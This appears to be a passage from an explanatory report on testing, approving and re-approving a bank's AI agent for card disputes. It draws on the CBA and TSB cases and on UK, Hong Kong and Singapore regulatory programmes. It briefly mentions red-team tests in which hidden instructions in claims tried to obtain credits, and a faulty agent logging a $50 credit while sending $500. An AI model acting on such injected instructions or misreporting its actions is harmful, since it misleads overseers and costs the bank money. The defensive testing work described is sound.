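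To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the bank needs 3,000 cases without a failure, which would take 30 days at 100 cases a day. At its usual rates, the agent would credit about 32 of each day's claims, refuse 40 and pass 28 to staff. Because it would decide only 72 claims a day, 3,000 decisions would take 42 days. The credits would total about $4,000 a day, and the bank could cap them at $6,000 a day.

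A 30-day trial in September would miss the year-end peak, when customers dispute payments for presents that arrived late or not at all. Shadow running would miss it too unless it ran then. The bank could run the agent in shadow through one peak before launch, or limit it to 25% of cases through its first December in use. Only the second would show how customers react to the agent at the busiest time.

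Complaints may take three weeks to arrive, so by day 30 the bank could have received them only for refusals from about the first nine days. The bank should keep the agent at the same stage for another three weeks before judging the refusals.

The small share of cases hides other effects. A fraudster who knows how to fool the agent reaches it with only one claim in 20, so he has little to gain until the agent handles every claim. Extra work elsewhere in the bank is also easy to miss. If a quarter of refused customers telephone the bank and each call takes 15 minutes, the trial's 40 refusals a day would cause two and a half hours of calls, which nobody would notice. At full volume, 800 refusals would cause 50 hours of calls a day.

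### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged this kind of effect in 2025. In June it began using an AI voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

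The Finance Sector Union took Commonwealth Bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. Union members said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones (Chalmers, 2025, *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'*). In August the bank reversed the job cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*).

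The bank drew a conclusion from a few weeks of the bot's live use as if it had been a formal trial. It had an estimate of the calls the bot saved but no adequate measure of how much work would remain for staff over the following months. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

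Both claims about the calls could be true. If the bot saved 2,000 calls a week while customers made 5,000 more for other reasons, staff would still have 3,000 more to answer. The bank could have separated the two effects by sending a random group of callers straight to an employee and comparing the groups. The claimed saving was also small. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's newer service platform handles more than two million conversations a month, or about 460,000 a week. A change of 2,000 would be about 0.4% of that, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

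The disputes bank should therefore measure all the staff time spent on each claim the agent handles, including later calls and complaints, and compare it with the time spent on claims that staff decided. It should also keep enough trained staff until the agent has been through a peak period.

### Rules for widening, holding and stopping

The bank sets its rules before the trial, when nobody knows the results. The rules require that fewer than 3% of the agent's decisions be wrong. Experts recheck all 72 decisions each day, which takes three employees at 20 minutes per decision. The table gives the rules for raising the agent's share of cases from 5% to 25%. The table's running score comes from a statistical method explained below.

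| Action | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Widen | The running score has reached 20; 30 days of cases and three more weeks for complaints have passed; no letter has revealed another customer's data; and claims take no more staff time than those that staff decide |
| Hold | The agent has not yet met every condition for widening, the experts are more than two days behind, or something unusual, such as a courier strike, makes the results hard to interpret |
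| Stop | The running score has fallen to 1/20, a credit has exceeded a limit, a letter has revealed another customer's data, or the fallback has failed |

Any manager on duty may stop the agent, but the independent validators must agree before the bank widens the trial. If the developers fix the agent, the bank must judge it as a different system, so scoring starts again and the agent returns to an earlier step.

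### Why frequent looks can pass a poor agent

Suppose the agent's true error rate is exactly 3%, so it should not pass. If the bank tests it once at the usual 95% level, the agent has at most a 5% chance of passing. But suppose the project team repeats the test every week and widens the trial as soon as the agent passes. In the first week, the agent makes 504 decisions and, on average, about 15 errors. It would pass with eight or fewer, which happens about 3% of the time. Over four weekly tests, it has about a 10% chance of passing at least once. Testing daily would raise that chance further.

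The bank should check for serious faults every day. Frequent checks to decide whether to stop the agent do not give a poor agent extra chances to pass.

The bank can decide when to widen the trial using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test compares two possible error rates, in this case 3%, which is too high, and 2%, which the bank would accept. The running score starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 98/97, because correct decisions are slightly more likely at the 2% rate, and each wrong decision multiplies it by 2/3.

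For an agent with a 3% error rate, the average multiplier is

0.97 × 98/97 + 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. However long the game lasts, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The bank can therefore check the score after every decision and widen the trial when it reaches 20, with no more than a 5% chance of passing an agent whose error rate is at the limit. By the same reasoning, if an agent has a 2% error rate, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/20.

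An agent that made no errors would reach 20 after 293 decisions, and each error means it needs about 40 more correct decisions. An agent with a 2% error rate would need about 1,540 decisions on average, or three weeks of the trial. One with a 6% error rate would fall to 1/20 after a little over 200 decisions, or about three days.

The guarantee assumes that errors are independent. If a new scam fools the agent 30 times in one afternoon, the score will fall sharply. A long quiet period could raise it too far. This is one reason the bank's rules require 30 days even if the score reaches 20 in the first week. The score doesn't cover rare, severe failures, so the bank still relies on limits and hard stops for those.

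### Supervised trials in the United Kingdom

A bank can run such a trial by itself, but in some places a supervisor will help. The FCA's AI Live Testing programme is for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with real customers. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) required firms to run effective tests before applying. For a lending model, it suggested limiting the number of loans, adding human oversight and having clear procedures for stopping.

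The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases for the programme. The firm first discusses the system's use, design and risks with the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. They then assess whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. In the last phase, the firm runs the system live and evaluates the results with the FCA. The programme takes about six months for each group of firms.

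Towers (2026) writes in the FCA's *AI Live Testing* that the programme tests the whole AI system, including its human checks and input and output controls, because the risks depend on how a firm uses the model. The disputes bank defines what it is approving similarly.

The FCA chose seven firms for the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Their uses included debt resolution and complaints handling, which resembles the disputes agent's work (Fintech News). Eight more firms joined in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, according to Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications*. The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026) reports that the second group's systems include agents and that testing should finish by the end of 2026.

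In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the programme, in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples concentrate on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of firms' AI and advises firms to compare their own uses with the examples. On its *FS25/5* page, the FCA promises a full evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

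Taking part does not count as approval. The terms exclude auditing, technical certification and compliance with other frameworks, and the FCA may end a firm's participation at any time. The FCA may give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify one of its rules, but that applies only to the specific issue. A few respondents to the 2025 proposal wanted more protection for firms that disclose failures. The terms do not include it, so a firm that reports a fault has to trust the FCA to respond fairly.

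### Hong Kong's sandbox

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, runs its generative AI sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre. Banks in the second group work on a dedicated platform there, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI Innovation*. The HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) describes the sandbox as a "risk-controlled environment" in which banks develop and test new uses. The sandbox can therefore help earlier than the FCA's programme, which requires a system that is ready for customers.

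The HKMA's report on the first group found that AI cut the time to prepare reports of suspicious transactions by 30% to 80%, and the time to process documents from a day to about five minutes (The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*). These time savings may justify a project, but they are weak evidence for approving an agent, because a report prepared faster can still identify the wrong customer.

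In 2026 the authorities opened the sandbox to securities firms, insurers and pension providers. In August they chose 30 institutions to test 36 uses of AI, according to FinanceAsia's *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*. The Hong Kong Government says this group will focus on agents, in work such as payments and insurance claims, and on AI that oversees other AI. One example in the annex from the pensions regulator, MPFA (2026), is a system that assesses a chatbot's answers in real time.

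The authorities prioritised proposals that were innovative, technically complex and potentially valuable to the industry. They did not say they had judged the systems safe, so a place in the sandbox is not evidence of safety, and a bank has no basis for treating it as approval.

### Whether a live trial experiments on customers

One objection to live trials is that they use customers as test subjects. The people in the disputes bank's lottery did not volunteer, and most of the benefit goes to the bank and to later customers. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, it will make about 43 errors in a 30-day trial, and some will deny people money they are owed.

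The usual reply is that employees make mistakes too, and that launching without a trial would expose 2,000 customers a day instead of 100. This reply is valid only if earlier tests gave the bank reason to think the agent would do no worse than staff. It also doesn't address the 43 cases, so the bank needs specific safeguards.

Caps on credits mainly protect the bank. A cap on the number of cases limits how many customers the agent can harm, but redress does more for each customer harmed. Since experts recheck every decision in this trial, the bank can correct a wrongful refusal within two days, pay the customer and apologise before the customer has to complain. It can't do this for every case at full volume, so customers in the trial may be better protected than those who come later. Customers also keep their legal rights during a trial, including the deadlines for refunds.

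The bank should tell customers that an AI agent is deciding their claim and let them ask for a person instead. If customers with complicated claims are more likely to ask, the agent will get easier cases than it would otherwise, which weakens the trial's evidence. The bank should record who opts out and why, and keep offering the choice after launch so that the trial resembles later use.

Excluding vulnerable customers, such as people who are seriously ill or recently bereaved, is the hardest safeguard to judge. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* warns that automation can remove human support where it would help, a particular risk for vulnerable customers. But a trial that leaves them out can't show how the agent treats them. If they make up 10% of customers, and the agent is wrong in 8% of their cases and 2% of everyone else's, the trial would show a 2% error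 rate. After launch the overall rate would be 2.6%, still under the bank's 3% limit, and would not reveal the higher rate among vulnerable customers.

Respondents to the FCA's proposal considered testing critical for systems designed to support vulnerable consumers. The disputes bank can include vulnerable customers in the step where an employee approves every action, and measure the agent's proposals for them separately. The bank should not let the agent decide their claims alone until these results meet the same 3% limit. It will not recognise every vulnerable customer in advance, so the agent must also pass a claim to staff when a message mentions, for example, a death in the family.

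## The decision to go live, sign-off and renewed approval

Once complaints from the disputes agent's limited live trial have had time to arrive, the bank has more than seven months of results, some of them bad. Someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to approve the agent. The bank also has to decide what would end that approval, because the agent will soon change.

### Who recommends, who challenges and who decides

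The head of card disputes recommends the launch and presents the evidence. Independent validators challenge the evidence and can block the launch. Because the agent is in the high tier, the decision belongs to a senior executive outside the department, here the chief operating officer (COO). The COO can refuse even if everyone else agrees, perhaps because the savings don't justify the risk, but cannot override the validators or a failed hard stop. If the head of card disputes thinks the validators are wrong, the board's risk committee can ask another team to repeat the review, while the agent stays at its current stage.

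The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) divides the work similarly in its *Response to Consultation* (2026), written for the FSB. AIUC would add outside assessors where a firm's own staff lack the necessary independence, skills or access to evidence. The firm would still decide whether it can accept the risk.

Certavixx Technologies, another company that responded to the FSB, attached a working paper by its founder, Hemant Julka, *From Model Validation to Agentic Assurance* (2026). Julka warns against separate sign-offs "that leave no one accountable for the whole". At the disputes bank, the security team could approve the agent's login, the compliance team its letters and the validators its error rates, without anyone asking whether staff could take over its cases. The chief operating officer's signature therefore has to cover the whole system.

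In the United Kingdom, a senior manager can also be personally liable. The authorities introduced the senior managers regime for banks in 2016 to make individuals more accountable, according to the Bank of England. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to a former bank executive quotes one of the regime's rules, which requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. When a system fails, the PRA looks at what the manager did beforehand, and the failure alone does not break the rule. The PRA does not let managers pass their responsibility to a supplier.

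Someone who is personally liable for signing off a system has a strong reason to ask questions. But they may also be tempted to collect written assurances from others instead of finding out whether the system works.

### What the decision file holds

The decision file contains the evidence that the chief operating officer relies on. Someone who has never met the project team should be able to work out from it what the bank approved and why. It holds:

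- the permitted use, including what the agent must not do;
- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions;
- the acceptance criteria, with the date on which the bank fixed each one;
- all results, including failed and abandoned tests;
- open findings, each with an owner and a date for the repair;
- accepted exceptions, with the reason and the name of the person who accepted each;
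- the fallback and the results of its last drill;
- the monitoring limits at which the bank restricts or stops the agent;
- the signatures;
- the expiry date.

Supporting logs should record what the agent did, such as the documents it opened and the credits it posted. A language model can also explain its reasoning, but AIUC points out that the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision. The bank can keep these explanations if it labels them as unverified.

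Here is the completed record for the disputes agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Credit, refuse or refer disputed card payments. Up to 500 randomly assigned cases a day (25%) and $500 per credit. No decisions for customers known to be vulnerable |
| Versions | Model release of 12 February, instructions 14, tools 6, permissions 9. Two people compared them with the live system on 23 October |
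| Criteria | Version 1, 2 March. Version 2, 11 May, added attacks by merchants |
| First test | Failed. The agent wrongly refused 26 of 300 valid claims for digital purchases (limit 21) |
| Retest, new cases | Passed. No hard stop failed. The agent credited 38 of 2,000 invalid claims (limit 47) and refused at most 17 of 300 valid claims of any type (limit 21). Hidden instructions obtained 1 credit in 600 attacks and 0 refusals in 600 (limit 1 each). Wrongful refusals were 0.1 points above staff, with an upper bound of 0.6 (limit 1) |
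| Live trial | 41 of 2,160 decisions were wrong (1.9%). The running score reached 20 on day 22. No letter revealed another customer's data |
| Open finding | A customer can make the agent reopen a closed case repeatedly (medium). The head of card disputes must have this repaired by 30 November |
| Accepted exception | The trial did not cover the December peak. The lead validator accepts this for 25% of cases only |
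| Fallback | In the last drill, the final credit posted five minutes after the order to stop. The night shift may give that order |
| Monitoring | The agent stops at $30,000 of credits or 250 refusals in a day, or after one leak of customer data. Staff recheck 60 refusals a day |
| Decision | **Conditional approval.** The department keeps all eighty trained employees until the approval expires. If it misses the repair date, the agent returns to 5% of cases |
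| Signatures | Head of card disputes, recommends, 22 October. Lead validator, agrees, 23 October. Chief operating officer, approves, 26 October |
| Expiry | 28 February, or any earlier material change |

The bank keeps the failed first test in the record because it shows the chief operating officer where the agent is weakest. It also shows that the bank has used the one retest its criteria allowed.

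The exception is the main reason for the 25% limit. If the agent does badly in December, three-quarters of customers will be unaffected, and the eighty employees can take back its 500 cases a day. The bank must decide again before the agent can handle all 2,000.

Each condition has a consequence if the department doesn't meet it. Without a consequence, the department could miss the repair date and keep asking for another month, and the bank would in practice have approved the agent with the fault.

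### How TSB decided to go live

Regulators published an almost meeting-by-meeting account of how TSB, a British bank, decided to go ahead with its failed computer migration of April 2018. The migration did not involve AI. At the time, TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a new platform, which Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS designed, built and tested.

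TSB planned to move in November 2017 but fell behind. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), the board asked for a new plan on 20 September. Nine days later, before the plan was ready, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. Outside consultants had calculated that, at the current pace, even a reduced set of 38,848 user tests would take until the end of February. The new plan included slightly more tests but assumed nearly all would be finished by the end of December. TSB did not complete them until April, after postponing some of the platform's functions.

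TSB had planned to repeat its earlier tests once the later code was in place, to check that everything still worked, but it ran out of time and relied on partial checks made during other work. The board learned this on 10 April and did not specifically challenge it. Directors asked management to confirm that the amount of testing was "appropriate and reasonable", and management promised an answer on 18 April, the day of the decision to go live.

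TSB also dropped its plan to test, together and under heavy load, the two data centres that would share its customers. The test would have put cash machines out of service for three to four hours, so TSB accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one centre, assuming that both had the same configuration. After the launch, a configuration error sent some customers who had logged in at one centre to the other, where they had no active session. The FCA concluded that the full test would probably have found the problem. TSB had considered the risk of interrupting services but not the risk of leaving out the test, and it made the decision outside the proper committee.

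TSB also accepted weak assurance from its supplier, SABIS, which relied on 85 other companies. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to TSB's chief information officer that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests and that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed on 10 April. The PRA called these confirmations, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention". All but one listed unfinished tasks or tests. The chief information officer summarised SABIS's assurance for the board in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in the project's evidence store but not in the board's papers.

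On 18 April the board considered a 972-page memo. Eight essential functions still had to pass their tests or get a workaround, and four of the twelve written confirmations that departments were ready had not arrived. The risk and internal audit functions reassured the board that the main risks had been properly managed and reported. A board subcommittee allowed the migration to start the next day.

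The platform went live on 22 April. The next day, only about 10% of internet banking login attempts succeeded, and 59% of payments attempted there failed. Callers who reached the telephone system waited about 90 minutes. TSB could not go back to the old platform, and its incident instructions covered only the first 48 hours. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* reports that the total cost was £366 million and that the chief executive lost his job.

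In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps over the supplier. It did not find that he acted dishonestly or recklessly. All three fines include a 30% discount for settling.

TSB's business owners, risk function and internal auditors all took part. A bank with an AI agent could likewise have the right committees and still approve a poor system. Its equivalent of the SABIS letter might be an email in which the model's developer says it expects the next release to behave like the last one. But the disputes bank is safer than TSB in one respect, because it can return every case to staff as long as it keeps enough people to handle them.

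### A checklist compared with a safety case

TSB's executives had to complete an "Assurance Matrix", which the PRA describes as a checklist of questions. The matrix set five parts of the programme, such as infrastructure and data, against four performance standards. For each combination, the executives answered questions and stored the supporting evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for TSB's platform would have included the claim that it could serve all the bank's customers, based on a load test in one data centre. That test supports the claim only if the two data centres would work together as intended, and TSB had little evidence of this beyond suppliers' assurances and the few services already running in both. Someone completing a checklist could truthfully have recorded that the load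 test had passed without stating this assumption, but writing out the argument would have meant stating it, and a director might then have asked who had checked it.

The disputes bank could make this argument about its largest daily loss:

- Claim: in one day, the agent cannot wrongly credit customers with more than $30,000.
- The payment system stops the agent at that amount. Evidence: 20 simulated days at the new cap.
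- The system counts each credit when it accepts the request, so delayed credits cannot slip past the cap. Evidence: the drill with the slow payments interface.
- The agent has no other way to move money. Evidence: a review of its tools and its login.
- Nobody has changed the cap or the login since the tests. Evidence: a daily comparison with the approved settings.

If the review found that the login could also issue refunds through an old system, the claim would fail, even with a perfect result in the 20 simulated days.

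Both companies that wrote to the FSB want firms to document this kind of assurance before deployment. AIUC asks for a written conclusion on each material or high-risk use, covering the evidence, the remaining risks, who is accountable and which changes would require a new review. Julka wants the most consequential systems to have "a structured argument supported by evidence, not a narrative compliance pack".

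Both companies also sell services in this field. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and labels each piece of evidence with codes from its own standard, AIUC-1. Julka argues from principle and does not show that firms with safety cases have fewer failures. The TSB case supports the argument better than either submission does, though it is only one case.

The project team usually writes the safety case, and a team that wants to launch can write a persuasive one. The validators should therefore try to disprove each claim before judging how well it is argued. Checklists work better than safety cases for routine steps that people forget. Knight Capital needed a second person to confirm that all eight servers had the new code, and a one-line checklist would have prompted that check more reliably than a safety case.

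### Which changes reopen the approval

The disputes agent's approval expires on 28 February even if nothing changes. Certavixx prefers reviews triggered by events, since reviews that follow only the calendar come too late for a new model and too often for a system that hasn't changed. The bank needs both kinds of review, because fraudsters can change their methods without anyone at the bank recording an event.

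The table draws on the changes that AIUC and Julka list, with the tests the disputes bank would repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| New model release or settings | All tests of the agent's decisions and letters, red-teaming, shadow running and a capped trial | Chief operating officer |
| New instructions | The regression set, plus full tests for the affected claims or letters | Lead validator |
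| New tool | Direct attempts to misuse it, hidden instructions, failure drills and the regression set | Chief operating officer, if it can move money or reach new data |
| Higher limit or wider access | Direct tests of the new limit, larger claims and a capped trial | Chief operating officer |
| New use or group of customers | Everything, starting with the risk tier | Chief operating officer |
| Fewer staff or human checks | Planted errors and a drill of the fallback | Lead validator |
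| Incident, new scam or worse results | Cases like those that went wrong, and the criteria they affect | Lead validator, who may restrict the agent at once |

The chief operating officer still needs the validators' agreement in each case.

AIUC generally prefers targeted tests to a complete repeat, provided the firm can show that the change leaves the rest of the system unaffected. This is often easy to show for the payment system. A new model release doesn't alter the program that rejects a $501 credit, so the bank can keep the evidence from testing that program. It is much harder to show when the instructions change, because a sentence about cancelled subscriptions might affect how the language model reads a claim for a cancelled flight. The bank should therefore run a broad set of cases after every change of wording.

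### How a regression set works

The regression set is a fixed collection of cases that the bank runs on both the old and new versions of the agent. For a disputes agent, the bank might keep 1,000 cases covering every type of claim, the known attacks and each past incident. The validators keep the cases hidden from the developers.

Suppose the old version decides 975 cases correctly and the new one 977. The new version corrects 20 of the old version's errors but makes 18 new ones, 12 of which concern cancelled subscriptions. The bank would miss this if it compared only the totals. It should hold the change back and find out why the new version gets those 12 cases wrong.

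Some of those 18 errors may be unrelated to the change, since the agent's answers vary between runs. The bank can measure this variation by running the old version several times. If an average of 10 cases switch from right to wrong between two runs of the same version, 18 or more would switch by chance in only about one in 70 comparisons. The cluster of subscription cases would be suspicious even if the total were normal.

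The bank should compare each new version with the last fully approved version as well as the previous one. A test on 1,000 cases can't reliably detect a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the error rate, so ten successive changes of that size could all pass and together raise the rate by three points.

A regression set also becomes less reliable with use. Even if the developers never see the cases, they learn which versions passed, and over time they keep the changes that suit this set. The validators could replace a fifth of the cases every three months and keep the rest for comparison. The set can show that a change did damage, but the validators also need new cases to check that the agent still meets its measured limits, such as giving a credit on fewer than 3% of invalid claims.

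### When the vendor changes or retires the model

A bank that rents its model doesn't control when the model changes. Its contract should already guarantee a named version and notice of changes. Julka also wants a firm to secure the ability to keep or restore an approved configuration, and to have a tested exit plan.

The bank should work out how much notice it needs. Its first approval took 33 weeks, from the start of testing on 9 March to the signature on 26 October. A replacement model would take less time, because the test cases exist and the payment system hasn't changed. The bank might need four weeks for tests, two for shadow running and about seven for the capped trial and the wait for complaints. That is 13 weeks if nothing fails, so six months' notice would leave room for a complete second attempt. With three months' notice, a replacement would be about on time at best, even if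 it passed everything.

The bank should start testing the replacement while the old model still works, and run it in shadow on the same claims. It can then examine every case where the two models disagree. If the replacement hasn't passed by the day the old model is withdrawn, the cases go to staff. The bank will then be under pressure to waive a criterion, as TSB was when it was trying to keep its date. It is more likely to resist if it still has enough trained staff.

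Sometimes a vendor changes a model without notice, and the bank learns from its weekly test cases that the version in use is no longer the one in the decision file. The bank should restore the approved version if it can. Otherwise, it should stop the agent from deciding claims until the new version has passed the tests in the first row of the table. The agent could still prepare cases for staff, provided its hard stops still work.

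### Whether one approval can cover a system that changes every week

This procedure would not work if the developers rewrote the instructions every week. If each version needed 13 weeks of evidence, the bank would never have an approval for the version in use.

One proposed answer is to check each action when the agent attempts it. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes SAFR, the white paper that MAS published with financial firms in July 2026, as a shift to this approach. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR has four parts: an identity for each agent, a repository of the firm's rules, a "disposition engine" that decides what happens to each proposed action, and a tamper-evident log of those decisions. The engine can allow an action, allow it but flag it for monitoring, send it to a person or reject it.

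For the disputes agent, the engine might work like this:

| Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit $120 to the account that made the payment | Goes ahead |
| Credit $80 to a customer with four other disputes this month | Goes ahead, flagged |
| Credit $700 | Goes to an employee |
| Credit $120 to a different account | Rejected |
| Refuse a valid claim for $120 | Goes ahead |

The law firm Charltons argues for such checks in Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*. It says that even a perfectly assessed model can take a forbidden action in production, so assurance has to cover the action as well as the model. A checkpoint also works at the agent's speed and stays in place when the model changes.

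The last row of the table shows the limit of this approach. The agent has the authority to refuse claims, so a program that checks authority would not flag a mistaken refusal. It would also miss a $120 credit based on a forged receipt. To catch either error, the checkpoint would have to assess the claim itself. Checks at each action can replace much of the evidence about what the agent is able to do, but very little of the evidence about whether it decides correctly.

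Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the SAFR checkpoint. Either the agent produces a record of each action before taking it, or a gateway intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. A gateway is probably easier to approve, because it checks what the agent actually sends. With the first method, a faulty agent could record a $50 credit but send one for $500, and the mismatch could go unnoticed unless something else compared the two.

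SAFR does not require firms to do any of this. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a hint of future guidance. Charltons makes the reasonable guess that MAS inspectors will still ask about it, since earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape MAS's conversations with firms.

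Constant monitoring doesn't remove the need for approval. Julka objects to the phrase "continuous validation" because software can monitor for breaches continuously but can't supply independent judgement. Julka suggests combining constant monitoring with revalidation after certain events and a periodic, full independent review.

The bank can also change the agent less often. Many weekly changes are small improvements to the instructions and could wait for a monthly release. This would cut 52 reviews a year to 12. If some changes can't wait, the chief operating officer could approve a procedure for them in advance. New instructions would have to pass the regression set, then run on 5% of cases for a week before wider use, with the payment limits unchanged. New models, tools and permissions would still need their own approval.

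Some harmful changes would reach customers, about one a year if a tenth of 52 weekly changes were harmful and the procedure caught 80% of those. The payment limits would cap the bank's losses, and the daily rechecks of refusals would give staff a chance to find harmed customers. Because the procedure depends on those limits, the rules in the checkpoint need at least as much protection as the model.
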